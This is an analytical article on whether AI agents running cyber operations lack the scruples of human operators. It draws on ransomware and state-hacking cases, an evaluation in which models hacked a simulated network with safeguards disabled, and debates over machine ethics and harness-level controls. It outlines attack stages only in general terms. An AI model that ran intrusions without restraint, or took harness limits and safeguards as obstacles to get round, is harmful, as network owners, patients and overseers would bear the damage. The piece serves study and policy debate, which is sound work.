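# AI systems trained to conduct cyber operations, and the ethical limits they lack

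## What the worry about AI cyber operators is

A cyber operation is an organised effort to enter, spy on, disrupt or defend computer systems. States, criminal gangs, companies and individuals all mount them. Until recently, people made nearly all the decisions in an operation and used software for narrow, repetitive jobs. AI systems can now make many of those decisions, so they can act as the operator, meaning whoever carries out the operation's steps. Some writers on security and ethics worry that these systems may lack the scruples that can restrain a person. Someone who has broken into a hospital's network may decide not to switch off its machines, because it seems wrong or because they can't bear the thought of the patients. An AI system may have no such scruple, because developers can teach it to break in without giving it one.

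### Cyber operations and who runs them

An operation against a network usually proceeds in stages. The operator first finds out which machines face the internet, what software they run and who works there. The operator then gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a message that tricks an employee. This typically gives the operator only an ordinary user's rights on a single machine, so much of the work is gaining wider permissions, moving to other machines and keeping a way back in. The operator can then carry out the operation's purpose, which may be to copy, alter or lock files, or to stop equipment that the machines control. Real operations often return to earlier stages. They also involve many small choices. One simulated attack on a company network, which the UK government's AI Security Institute uses to test AI models, has 32 steps, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous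 AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026).

Spying, sabotage, crime and authorised testing can all pass through these stages, but they differ in purpose and permission. A spy wants information and prefers that the owner never notices. A saboteur wants something to stop working. Criminals mostly want money, and often get it with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Penetration testers break in because the owner has hired them to, within limits both sides agree beforehand. Happe and colleagues distinguish this work from a vulnerability assessment, which is typically an automated search for weaknesses, whereas a penetration tester goes on to exploit a real one.

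In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) sorts attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a political or social cause), thrill seekers and insiders. These categories overlap. He notes that some criminal groups include state hackers working on the side, and that some may take direction from the government that shelters them. He says only states can claim that their attacks are legitimate.

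A security tester and a thief use much the same commands to copy a password file. What makes one act acceptable and the other a crime is something outside the machine, such as a contract, an order or a motive, which an AI system working through a command line may not be able to see.

### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a network, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that connects the model to tools and passes the results back. Suppose a company wants to find out-of-date programs on its servers. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model requests a scan of one machine, the harness runs the scan and returns the result, and the model reads the result and makes another request. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent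 Systems* (2026) does not count a system without this loop as an AI agent.

Writers disagree about what "harness" means. Some use it only for the software that runs the loop, and use "scaffold" for whatever gives the model access to tools. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the entire layer around the model, on the grounds that the two parts do not stay separate once an agent is running. The broader sense is more useful for discussing restraint because it covers everything an engineer can change without changing the model.

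*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that "the model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." Its evidence includes SWE-agent, a programming agent whose designers found that the choice of commands and feedback materially affected its behaviour. A claim about what "the AI" would do in a cyber operation is therefore a claim about a model in a particular harness, and may stop being true when either changes.

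Happe and colleagues point out that the harness is typically deterministic, while the model can act differently in the same situation on different runs. A correctly written rule in the harness applies every time, but a habit from training may or may not affect what the model does on a given run.

The older tools had no conscience either, but this mattered less. A vulnerability scanner could do only a fixed list of things, and a person read its output and decided what to do next. Computer worms are an old exception, because they copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone choosing each victim. With an AI agent, the model decides what to do next.

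### How the worry developed

Officials and researchers discussed autonomous cyber operations well before language models could conduct them, though they mostly feared error. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons expressly excluded cyber systems. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard (2017) reports that people familiar with the drafting described this as a practical choice, because working through the special problems of cyber would have delayed rules that the department urgently wanted for robots.

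The subject already had a small literature. Guarino's paper "Autonomous intelligent agents in cyber offence" dates from a 2013 conference in Tallinn. In 2017, a NATO research group met to plan software agents for cyber defence. The reading list in its report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), includes Guarino's paper next to one on constraints for "moral robots".

The public heard about AI cyber operators through MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme that the press described in 2014. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked the agency's documents, alleged that it was becoming autonomous, and there were signs that it might instantly strike back at the apparent source of an attack. He warned that a mistake by such a system could start a war. Two years later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines found and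 patched flawed code within seconds while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' software. Taddeo and Floridi (2018), in *Regulate artificial intelligence to avert cyber arms race*, also worried about escalation and urged states to agree on a doctrine for cyber skirmishes before they turned into conventional war.

Vignard noticed part of what was missing from all this. UN talks on autonomous weapons had covered "meaningful human control" for years, but the separate UN expert groups on cyber security had not discussed it, and different officials attended the two sets of meetings.

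In 2019, a Pentagon advisory board approved principles for how the Defense Department develops and uses AI. Soon after, Michael Hanna, an information warfare officer in the US Navy, went further and asked what ethical rules the agent itself would follow. His article, *It's Time to Take Seriously the Machine Ethics*, appeared with AFCEA, a military communications association. Hanna adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics for a defensive cyber agent, adding a duty to protect critical services that ranks below preventing injury to people and obeying orders. He recognized that this scheme made it hard to decide how an agent should weigh a single life against a service whose loss would do prolonged damage. He thought offensive agents would probably need different rules, but he did not propose any.

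These questions are no longer largely about future systems. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and by routes that the network's designers had not planted. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Outside the laboratory, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

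### The argument

Set out in steps, the worry about missing conscience runs like this:

1. The judgement and feelings of human operators limit what cyber operations do.
2. AI systems have neither.
3. Training can make an AI system good at cyber operations without giving it anything that does the same job.
4. So AI systems could run cyber operations without restraint.

The worry is about conduct more than aims. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. An attacker can pursue the same goal carefully or carelessly, and carelessness does more harm when one operator can work on a thousand networks at once.

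Whether human operators hold back often enough to make a difference is a factual question, and the argument matters much less if they rarely do. The claim about AI systems has weak support. *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* (Wilson and Donnelly, 2026) states that AI lacks the contextual reasoning and empathy needed to evaluate human suffering and to judge proportionality, the legal requirement that harm to civilians not be excessive for the military gain. The paper cites one source for this and tests no system. The claim also combines empathy, which is a feeling, with contextual reasoning, which a system can do more or less well and an experimenter can measure. An AI system might competently work out what a power cut would do to a dialysis ward without feeling anything about it.

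An observation about people gives some support to the claim about training. Security professionals traditionally learned their trade over years, and Happe and colleagues note that this education included ethics and socialisation into the profession. Someone who simply instructs a language model to write an attack skips those years, which leaves what they call a "capability-ethics gap". They mean a gap in the human user, but the reasoning also applies to AI systems. If people acquired skill and scruples together because of the way people learn, there is little reason to expect a system that learns differently to acquire them together. This does not show that developers are unable to add the scruples separately, but the argument is only about what could happen, so it does not depend on that stronger claim.

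The problem is in the argument's last step. Even if every earlier step is right, it follows only that an AI system could lack any restraint of its own. An operation runs without restraint only if nothing outside the system restrains it either, and the premises don't mention anything outside it. People who state the worry more loosely go straight from "it feels nothing" to "it will stop at nothing", so they leave out training as well.

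### A clinic's records on a ministry's server

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. An intelligence service wants to copy a foreign ministry's email from the ministry's server, which also stores a clinic's patient records.

A human operator might open one file, see a diagnosis and a home address, and leave the other files alone because taking them would be wrong, or because she would be ashamed to. This is felt restraint, which means holding back because of conscience, empathy, fear or shame.

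Now put an AI agent in her place, one whose developers trained it to keep away from medical data. It identifies the records, returns to the email and mentions in its report what it found. This is behavioural restraint: declining or limiting a harmful act, whatever goes on inside the operator. On this occasion the patients are exactly as well off as they were with the woman. (On another run the same agent might act differently. So might she, on another day.)

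Without that training too, the agent would copy anything useful it could. But if the service has configured the agent's harness to open only the mail folders, and an officer must approve any large transfer, the records are still not copied. This time the reason is imposed restraint, which is a limit set from outside, such as a blocked connection, a required approval or a law.

So an agent without feelings may still behave with restraint, and an agent with neither feelings nor restraint may still run into a limit. Feelings don't guarantee restraint in human operators, either. The woman might feel dreadful about the patients and copy the records anyway, because she has orders.

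An agent that leaves the clinic's files alone may simply have had no use for them, so its behavior is weak evidence of restraint. To test for restraint, an experimenter has to make the harmful act useful to the agent's task, for example by putting the password to the minister's mailbox in a patient's file. Restraint can also apply either to whether to take part in an operation at all or to how far to go once inside. Neither the woman nor the agents objected to stealing the ministry's email, but an operator who never refuses a job may still be scrupulous in carrying it out.

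Replacing a person with an AI agent does change who has power over the restraint. The woman's superiors can pressure her or find someone less troubled, but they cannot edit her conscience. Whoever controls an agent may be able to alter its harness in an afternoon, and in some cases the model's training as well. Happe and colleagues similarly point out that human approval helps a well-meaning user avoid accidents but does not stop a malicious one, who will approve the attack. If an attacker controls the whole system, the limits that matter are those imposed by others, such as the company that supplies the model, the owner of the target network or a court. How much these limits must make up for depends on how often conscience stopped human operators.

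## What holds human operators back

The worry about AI operators starts from the claim that judgement and feeling limit what human operators do. This is hard to check because an operator who recognises a hospital's network and leaves it alone creates no victim and no news story. Most cases on record therefore involve someone who resigned and talked, or who did the damage and then undid part of it. These cases still give some idea of what people object to, and whether they object early enough to matter.

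### Project Raven

In January 2019, Reuters described Project Raven, a hacking team in Abu Dhabi that worked for the government of the United Arab Emirates. More than a dozen of its members had worked in US intelligence, including Lori Stroud, who came from the National Security Agency in 2014. The team spied on foreign governments and suspected militants, and also on journalists and human rights activists who had criticised the monarchy. Stroud told Reuters that some of this was hard to stomach, but she kept working. She objected in 2017, when she found Americans among the targets. Her managers put her on leave, and she spoke to the FBI after returning to the United States. At least eight colleagues had left earlier, when an Emirati company took over the project from an American contractor. Some of them had asked about surveillance of Americans and disliked the vague answers.

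Stroud's training and the law had apparently determined in advance which targets would trouble her most. US intelligence agencies drill their staff in the rules against spying on fellow citizens, and an American who does it for a foreign government risks prison. Sympathy for the victims doesn't explain where she drew the line, since an Emirati dissident stood to lose at least as much as an American did. The project lost skilled people through the resignations but continued. In 2021, three former members agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges over their work.

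*Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023) summarises Sigurd Hovd's argument that military virtues depend on professional roles and institutions, so when soldiers lose their moral skill, institutions are the most likely cause. This fits the case of Raven, whose recruits brought their technical skill to Abu Dhabi while the agency's lawyers and inspectors stayed in Maryland. Professional codes of ethics have a similar weakness. A penetration tester who breaks one may lose clients, but that is no threat to someone whose only client asked them to break it.

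Britain's National Cyber Force carries out cyber operations against hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes the kind of institution that Raven's staff had left behind. Under its three principles, operations should be accountable, meaning legal and ethical; precise in their timing and targets; and calibrated, meaning that planners assess the likely effects, including the risk of escalation. Proposals go through several approval stages, and ministers, a commissioner, a tribunal and a parliamentary committee all oversee the force or have some power over it. Planners are also supposed to ask whether a lawful operation is the right thing to do. The force mentions learning from proposals that don't win approval, so the stages presumably stop some.

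According to The Record, the UK contrasts this approach with "reckless" operations by Russia and China. But the force wrote this description itself, partly to win public acceptance, and it keeps most of its work secret, so the public cannot check whether it follows its principles. If the principles work as described, most would apply equally to an operation by an AI agent, because they govern what the organisation may do.

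### Gangs that gave hospitals their files back

Some criminal gangs have helped hospitals recover from the gangs' own attacks, even though no minister or commissioner oversees them. On 14 May 2021, the Conti gang encrypted systems across Ireland's public health service, the HSE, and staff went back to pen and paper. The government said that day that it would not pay. Six days later, the gang posted the decryption key for free. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, concludes that recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key. Even with it, the HSE did not restore all its servers until September.

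This was a limited kindness. Paul's *Conti Cyber-group Aid Irish Health Board Despite Data Release Threat* reports that the gang was still threatening to release the data it had stolen. The gang also had plenty of time to work out whose network it was in. PwC found that the attackers had been inside for eight weeks and had spent part of the last two days browsing folders and opening files. On the day the gang released the key, the FBI identified at least 16 Conti attacks on US healthcare.

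PwC also notes that the attack would have been worse if the attackers had targeted medical devices, destroyed data on a large scale or encrypted the Covid vaccination system. They used fairly simple, well-known techniques and may not have had the ability or any reason to do more, so this isn't clear evidence of restraint.

The LockBit gang responded more slowly after one of its partners attacked SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, on 18 December 2022, delaying laboratory and imaging results. On 31 December, LockBit apologised, offered a free decryptor and said it had expelled the partner for breaking its rules. Those rules forbade attacks on institutions where damage to files could lead to death, according to INCIBE's *Cybersecurity incident at SickKids hospital* (2023). Dissent (2022), in *LockBit 3.0 gives Sick Kids free decryptor*, welcomed the gesture but noted that the gang hadn't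 explained why it took 13 days. By 1 January, SickKids had restored over 60 percent of its priority systems by itself and was still assessing whether to use the decryptor. ITBusiness.ca reported that the hospital had paid nothing, so LockBit probably wouldn't have received a ransom anyway.

Public apologies are poor evidence of what anyone felt because they are also advertisements, and private messages are better evidence. In February 2025, someone leaked about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a gang that included former members of Conti. The messages cover the gang's attack on Ascension, a large US hospital group. BushidoToken's *BlackBasta Leaks* (2025) follows the gang's discussion of the attack almost message by message.

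Black Basta began collecting Ascension employees' email addresses in November 2023. It encrypted the network on 8 May 2024 and read about the attack in the news the next day. A member called "tinker", who wanted to negotiate, proposed unlocking the hospitals' systems for free and demanding a ransom only for the stolen data, perhaps as much as $100 million. He feared that a patient would die and that the authorities would treat the attack as terrorism. He had also found a post by a doctor who had needed six hours to move a patient to palliative care and get a morphine prescription. SecurityWeek's *Black Basta Leak Offers Glimpse Into Group’s Inner Workings* reports that the mood seems to have changed after this. Tinker wrote that he didn't want "to go to hell if a child with a heart defect dies." Another member wanted to hand over the decryptor immediately on learning that Ascension was a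 group of hospitals.

By 13 May, the gang had supplied the decryptor and sent Ascension what it presented as proof that it had deleted the data. BushidoToken concludes that the gang apparently received no ransom. "gg", whom researchers generally consider a leader, told the others to stop attacking hospitals. Ascension had already diverted ambulances and took about six weeks to restore its electronic medical records.

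It is unclear whether the gang made these concessions out of conscience or fear of the police. The same people expressed both, sometimes almost at the same time, and BushidoToken cautions that gg's early concern for cancer patients may have been sarcasm. A death in a hospital would cause guilt and also draw the FBI's attention, so giving back the files would make sense to a frightened criminal as well as to a remorseful one. In the published accounts, tinker's plan for a free decryptor comes before the doctor's post, and it came with a list of dangers to the gang, which suggests that fear was the main motive. But fear of the police doesn't obviously explain the remark about hell, and it had not kept the gang away from Ascension in the first place.

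There is further reason to doubt a lasting change of heart. eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks* doubts that the gang avoids healthcare. In November 2023, someone offering gg access to a Catholic healthcare facility asked whether it bothered him that the facility was a church, and he answered "No".

### How people set their scruples aside

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people with ordinary moral standards stop applying them to their own acts. They may find a worthy cause for the act, give it a milder name, or compare it with something worse. They may hand the responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group. They can play down the damage, blame the victims, or think of them as less than human.

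Black Basta's messages show several ways that operators distance themselves from the harm they cause. When gg insisted that the gang were "pentesters" and not "killers", he used the name of a lawful profession and compared himself with murderers. In a negotiation with a healthcare provider that was cancelling surgery appointments, the gang wrote that its goal was "data, which you did not protect". The gang also divided the work, with one member running the attack and another handling the negotiation.

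Disengagement is probably easier at a distance. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. About 65 percent went to the maximum when the victim was in another room, 40 percent when he was in the same room, and 30 percent when they had to force his hand onto the shock plate. A cyber operator is usually much further away and sees machine names and lists of files. The doctor's post described one patient to the people who had locked the hospital's systems, which may be why it affected them, although by then they were also reading about themselves in the news.

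Research on the stress of cyber operations has mostly not dealt with guilt. Josiah Dykstra and Celeste Lyn Paul, researchers at the National Security Agency, surveyed operators around live operations and found that fatigue and frustration rose as the work went on. Their survey measured workload rather than guilt, so it doesn't show how often operators feel anything for the people affected. The results do point to a weakness that AI agents lack, because tired operators are more likely to damage the wrong thing by accident.

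### Change Healthcare and NotPetya

The ALPHV gang, also called BlackCat, once had a rule against attacking critical infrastructure. In December 2023, the FBI disrupted the gang and seized several of its websites. ALPHV responded by lifting the restriction, and its message to affiliates named hospitals and nuclear power plants as potential targets, according to SC Media. Healthcare became the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims the gang listed over the following months. US agencies thought the message was the likely reason.

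On 21 February 2024, ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare, a company that handles prescriptions, insurance claims and payments for much of the US health system. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* reports that 74 percent of nearly 1,000 hospitals surveyed said the attack directly affected patient care. Some patients waited longer for approval of treatment they needed. The attackers did not provide a free decryption key. They had also locked the backup systems, and the chief executive of the parent company, UnitedHealth, confirmed that he had paid a $22 million ransom, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. HIPAA Journal reports that the breach affected the data of 192.7 million people.

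Police pressure seems to have frightened Black Basta into concessions but provoked ALPHV into dropping a rule. This may be because fear restrains people who still have something to lose, and the FBI had already seized ALPHV's websites. Black Basta concluded from the Change Healthcare attack that hospitals might pay enormous sums and that the authorities would now be watching.

State operators may have less to fear, because they work for their own government. In October 2020, US prosecutors announced charges against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. NotPetya was malware that struck Ukrainian organisations on 27 June 2017 and spread around the world. It displayed a ransom note, but the indictment alleges that this was a ruse and that the attackers couldn't have restored the files of anyone who paid. They had spread the malware through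 Ukrainian accounting software and had earlier collected the identification numbers of organisations that used it, so they had some idea who would be hit first. They still designed it to spread to other organisations' connected networks.

One of those networks belonged to Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania with two hospitals. For about a week, it lost the computer systems that its cardiology, radiology and surgery departments relied on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of Heritage Valley and two companies at nearly $1 billion, and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide. The indictment also alleges that some of the attackers celebrated afterwards. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are true, replacing these officers with an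 AI agent would not have removed any restraint that protected Heritage Valley's patients.

### Restraint written into code

Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, had no feelings but was more selective than the people behind NotPetya. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Symantec, a security company, found that before interfering with any machinery, Stuxnet checked for motor drives from specific vendors, running at speeds that few industrial processes use. If the equipment didn't match, Stuxnet left it running normally.

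Stuxnet checked for its intended target before attacking, which protected a lot of people. Symantec's *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran. Stuxnet could have been a disaster for other factories if it had attacked whatever it found.

Stuxnet's check for its intended target protected other factories with the same controllers, such as cement plants, whatever its developers' motive. Nobody outside the operation knows whether they added the check out of concern for bystanders. A saboteur who wants to stay hidden also has reason to leave other factories alone. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. He also argues that the attackers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but chose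 to wear them out gradually, so that the damage would look like poor reliability.

The target check had limits that a person might not have had. It restricted sabotage but not infection, and Langner thinks the attackers expected and accepted the spread to uninvolved computers. They also could not switch off the malicious code on controllers it had already infected. In August 2010, Iran cut the malware's connection to the attackers' servers, and from then on it ran entirely by itself. Both the target check and the sabotage kept working after the attackers had lost control. If somebody had installed matching equipment for a harmless purpose, Stuxnet would have sabotaged that too.

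### What goes with the person

A shortage of skilled people limits cyber operations, as do the scruples of those who carry them out. The National Cyber Force says that success depends on having enough people with the right skills, many of which are scarce in Britain and abroad. Falliere and colleagues guessed that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, along with testers and managers. An organisation that wants to do something vile on a large scale has to find and keep enough competent people who are willing to do it.

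A gang also has to trust its members. The Record reports that a Ukrainian affiliate leaked Conti's internal messages because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that another insider exposed the gang after complaining about money. The person who leaked Black Basta's messages was apparently angry that it had hacked Russian banks. None of them seems to have acted out of concern for victims such as hospital patients. Like Stroud, the Ukrainian and the Black Basta leaker objected when the harm reached their own side. Still, Conti disbanded after its leak, which pity for its victims had never achieved, though many of its members went on to Black Basta.

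AI agents weaken this limit even if conscience never restrained people much. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network had no human help, and such a model can be copied without finding another person who will agree to the job. The people who remain can still go to prison, and a frightened commander may restrain an agent for the same reasons tinker wanted to unlock Ascension's systems. Approval stages and target checks can also remain if somebody builds them.

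Replacing human operators with an AI agent removes the chance that someone inside the operation will object to something no rule anticipated, unless the agent can object itself. Human operators objected unreliably and usually late, so the first premise of the argument is true only in a weak form. But when they did object, their employers had to deal with it. Raven's managers hired Stroud because they needed her skills, and this meant that someone who could talk to the FBI saw what they were doing.

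## Whether a machine can exercise ethical judgement

The second premise of the argument is that AI systems have neither judgement nor feelings. The claim about judgement is harder to settle. Ethical judgement here means noticing what matters morally, weighing it, and acting on the result. Philosophers, lawyers and roboticists have argued for years about whether a machine could do this, nearly always with armed robots in mind. Much of what they say is about machines in general, though not all of it applies to an agent that copies a ministry's email.

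### Whether rules can capture judgement

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons, which they expect to hold however good the technology becomes. In one, they argue that a programmed machine can't exercise moral judgement, because someone would first have to write moral judgement down as a complete set of instructions, which they think nobody can do.

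The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that even the subtlest code of conduct will sometimes seem wrong when applied mechanically. For example, an agent ordered to stay out of hospitals could still have attacked Change Healthcare, which was not a hospital, even though the attack on the company delayed patients' treatment. If the order also covered every company that hospitals depend on, it would rule out attacks on most electricity suppliers and software firms. Somebody would have to judge how much dependence is too much, because the order doesn't define that limit.

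Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that even following the existing laws of war is harder for a machine than it looks. The rules are of different kinds, the meaning of their words depends on context, and almost anything an agent knows might affect whether a rule applies. It is also unclear which ethical rules a machine should use, since the main ethical theories give different instructions, as Bellaby (2021) points out in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* An absolute rule would forbid opening a clinic's patient files, while a theory that weighs costs and benefits might allow it if the files contained a minister's password and the stakes were high enough.

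The objection from rules is weakest in assuming that a machine needs written instructions. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, replied that a machine could infer moral principles from a large set of sample cases. Developers now build language models in roughly this way, using text and examples rather than a complete written moral code. This defeats the claim that machines couldn't acquire judgement even in principle, though it doesn't show that any machine has acquired it.

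In 2014, a commission chaired by David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that nobody could program autonomous ground weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Omand has since changed his mind. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk in June 2026, he says it should now be possible to train an AI system to act ethically. Commanders would decide how much weight the system gives to military effect, civilian harm and uncertainty, and the system would log how it applied those weights. He doesn't claim that the machine would be a moral agent.

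### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. He gives several reasons in a paper published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017). A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. It feels no anger, frustration or fear. It can take in more information before acting, and it could watch the soldiers around it and report any crimes they commit. Engineers could also build it to avoid the mistake, which people make under stress, of fitting new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this mistake partly explains why an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

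According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, he judges robots against the average soldier, relying mainly on a 2006 US Army survey from the Iraq war in which soldiers admitted to war crimes or to seeing crimes that nobody reported. A machine could meet that standard and still do a lot of harm.

To show how a robot might meet it, Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the controls that carry them out. In a simulation with an armed drone, it worked like this:

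1. The drone's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and apply to every mission, and others come from the current orders. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports which one, so that the robot or a commander can plan something else.
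4. If none applies, it looks for an order that requires the attack. Without such an order, it blocks the attack.
5. It then takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least harm to bystanders. If that is still more harm than a table allows for a target of this importance, it tries a weaker weapon, and it blocks the attack if no weapon will do.
6. If the attack has passed every check, the governor sends it to the controls.

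In one test, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

To do this, the governor needed a map showing the cemetery and the hospital, and a rule about each. People had to specify how important the convoy was and how many deaths it was worth, and the researchers made up the table of these values for the demonstration. The governor also depended on other software to tell soldiers from civilians, which the researchers assumed would one day be accurate enough. So people had made most of the ethical judgements before the drone took off. The governor applied those judgements as an imposed restraint, which is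 useful whether or not the software that proposes the attacks has any judgement.

Even some of Arkin's opponents think machines might be able to tell legitimate targets from others. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow looks for a deeper moral objection to autonomous weapons, but concludes that the usual criticisms don't prove them inherently incapable of making this distinction. He still thinks using them against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

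### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues would object even if the governor worked perfectly, because they think a soldier should act for the right reasons as well as do the right thing. They imagine a sociopath who joins the army and kills only people he may lawfully kill, but is never moved by moral reasons. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to war. Armies can't screen out every such recruit, but deploying large numbers of them as a matter of policy would be worse. Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons would be much the same, because a machine lacks the attitudes that would let it treat anything as a reason. They don't conclude that such weapons are always wrong, and they accept that much better behaviour could outweigh the objection.

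*Should we stop killer robots?* gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement but slow reactions, who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine that can't act for moral reasons but picks the wrong target 5 percent of the time. Choosing the soldier would mean 15 more wrong targets in every hundred, and it is hard to see how the quality of his reasons would benefit those victims.

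Soldiers don't always act for good reasons, either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that, if reasons are what matters, a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is preferable to ordinary soldiers who might. If Russian officers celebrated after the NotPetya cyberattack, as alleged, that would suggest they had bad motives.

Leonard Kahn takes a middle position in the collection that Lucas and colleagues edited. He thinks an autonomous weapon shows basic respect for human dignity if it acts as a responsible combatant would. It must attack only when militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from others, target only combatants, and minimize accidental harm to everyone else. He leaves open whether any machine can do this. He thinks what the machine experiences doesn't matter, which seems right for the clinic's patients as well.

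But we can't ignore an agent's reasons completely, because they affect what it does next time. Two agents might both leave the clinic's files alone, one because it has worked out that copying them could hurt the patients, and the other because its training taught it to avoid folders labelled "patients". They behave identically until they find patient records in a folder labelled "export_04". A "reason" here is whatever the agent's behaviour depends on, and doesn't require feelings or consciousness. An experimenter can investigate it by changing the label and keeping the contents the same.

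Bellaby distinguishes a machine that acts autonomously, within limits its makers have set, from one that has autonomy and can reflect on its instructions and reject them. He thinks the second kind would be too unpredictable to use as a weapon. Lori Stroud was unpredictable in the same way to her managers at Project Raven. An organisation that buys an AI agent to run its cyber operations may not want one that can reject instructions as she did.

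### What feelings contribute

Arkin counts a machine's lack of emotion as an advantage. Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer writing in 2025 for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), thinks it is a serious loss. She accepts that emotions can lead to revenge killings and cruelty, but argues that empathy and caution are part of good judgement and check violence in confusing situations where the legal rules are hard to apply. She adds that people often can't explain why an AI system did something, so its behaviour is arguably no more predictable than a person's.

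Her point about predictability is stronger against a language model than against Arkin's governor, because each of the governor's refusals can be traced to a rule. A machine can also have a form of caution without feeling it. The governor, for example, blocks an attack until the target's identification is certain enough. It is less obvious what could replace empathy.

Psychopathy offers a rough test, because people with it can know the rules yet feel little for others. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what someone else thinks or feels, from affective empathy, sharing the feeling. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* describes an old observation that highly psychopathic people can understand emotional information without letting it guide what they do.

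Experiments with moral dilemmas partly support this. Researchers found that psychopaths, healthy people and delinquents who weren't psychopaths all judged the dilemmas in much the same way. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that people with strong psychopathic traits made different choices but similar moral judgments. *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses one possible explanation, that such people can tell right from wrong but aren't motivated enough to act on it.

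Other evidence suggests that the moral knowledge of people with psychopathy has gaps. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathy does affect judgements about causing emotional distress. It attributes the earlier results to the use of standard dilemmas, which test abstract principles. If so, a language model's good answers to these dilemmas are weak evidence of ethical judgement, because questions about abstract principles are likely to be the kind it answers best.

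*The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* states that psychopathic people commit a disproportionate share of violent and other crime, though not all of them are violent. This is weak evidence of how empathy alone affects conduct, because the definition of psychopathy already includes antisocial behaviour and often impulsiveness.

Studies of empathy alone find much weaker links with aggression and crime. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (2014), a review of research on adults, found little or no relation between the two. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014) combined 38 studies with 6,631 participants. Offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than non-offenders in cognitive empathy but only 0.19 lower in affective empathy, so crime was more strongly associated with failing to understand other people than with failing to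 share their feelings. An article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, similarly reports that affective empathy was not linked to less aggressive behaviour once the researchers had allowed for other kinds of empathy.

Planning may also make a difference. *The Role of Psychopathy in Subtypes of Aggression and Gun Violence* studied people from a high-risk community who had suffered violent injuries. Those with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy were more likely to have used guns reactively, but these traits didn't predict planned gun violence. Cyber operations are mostly planned, although findings about shootings may not apply to hacking.

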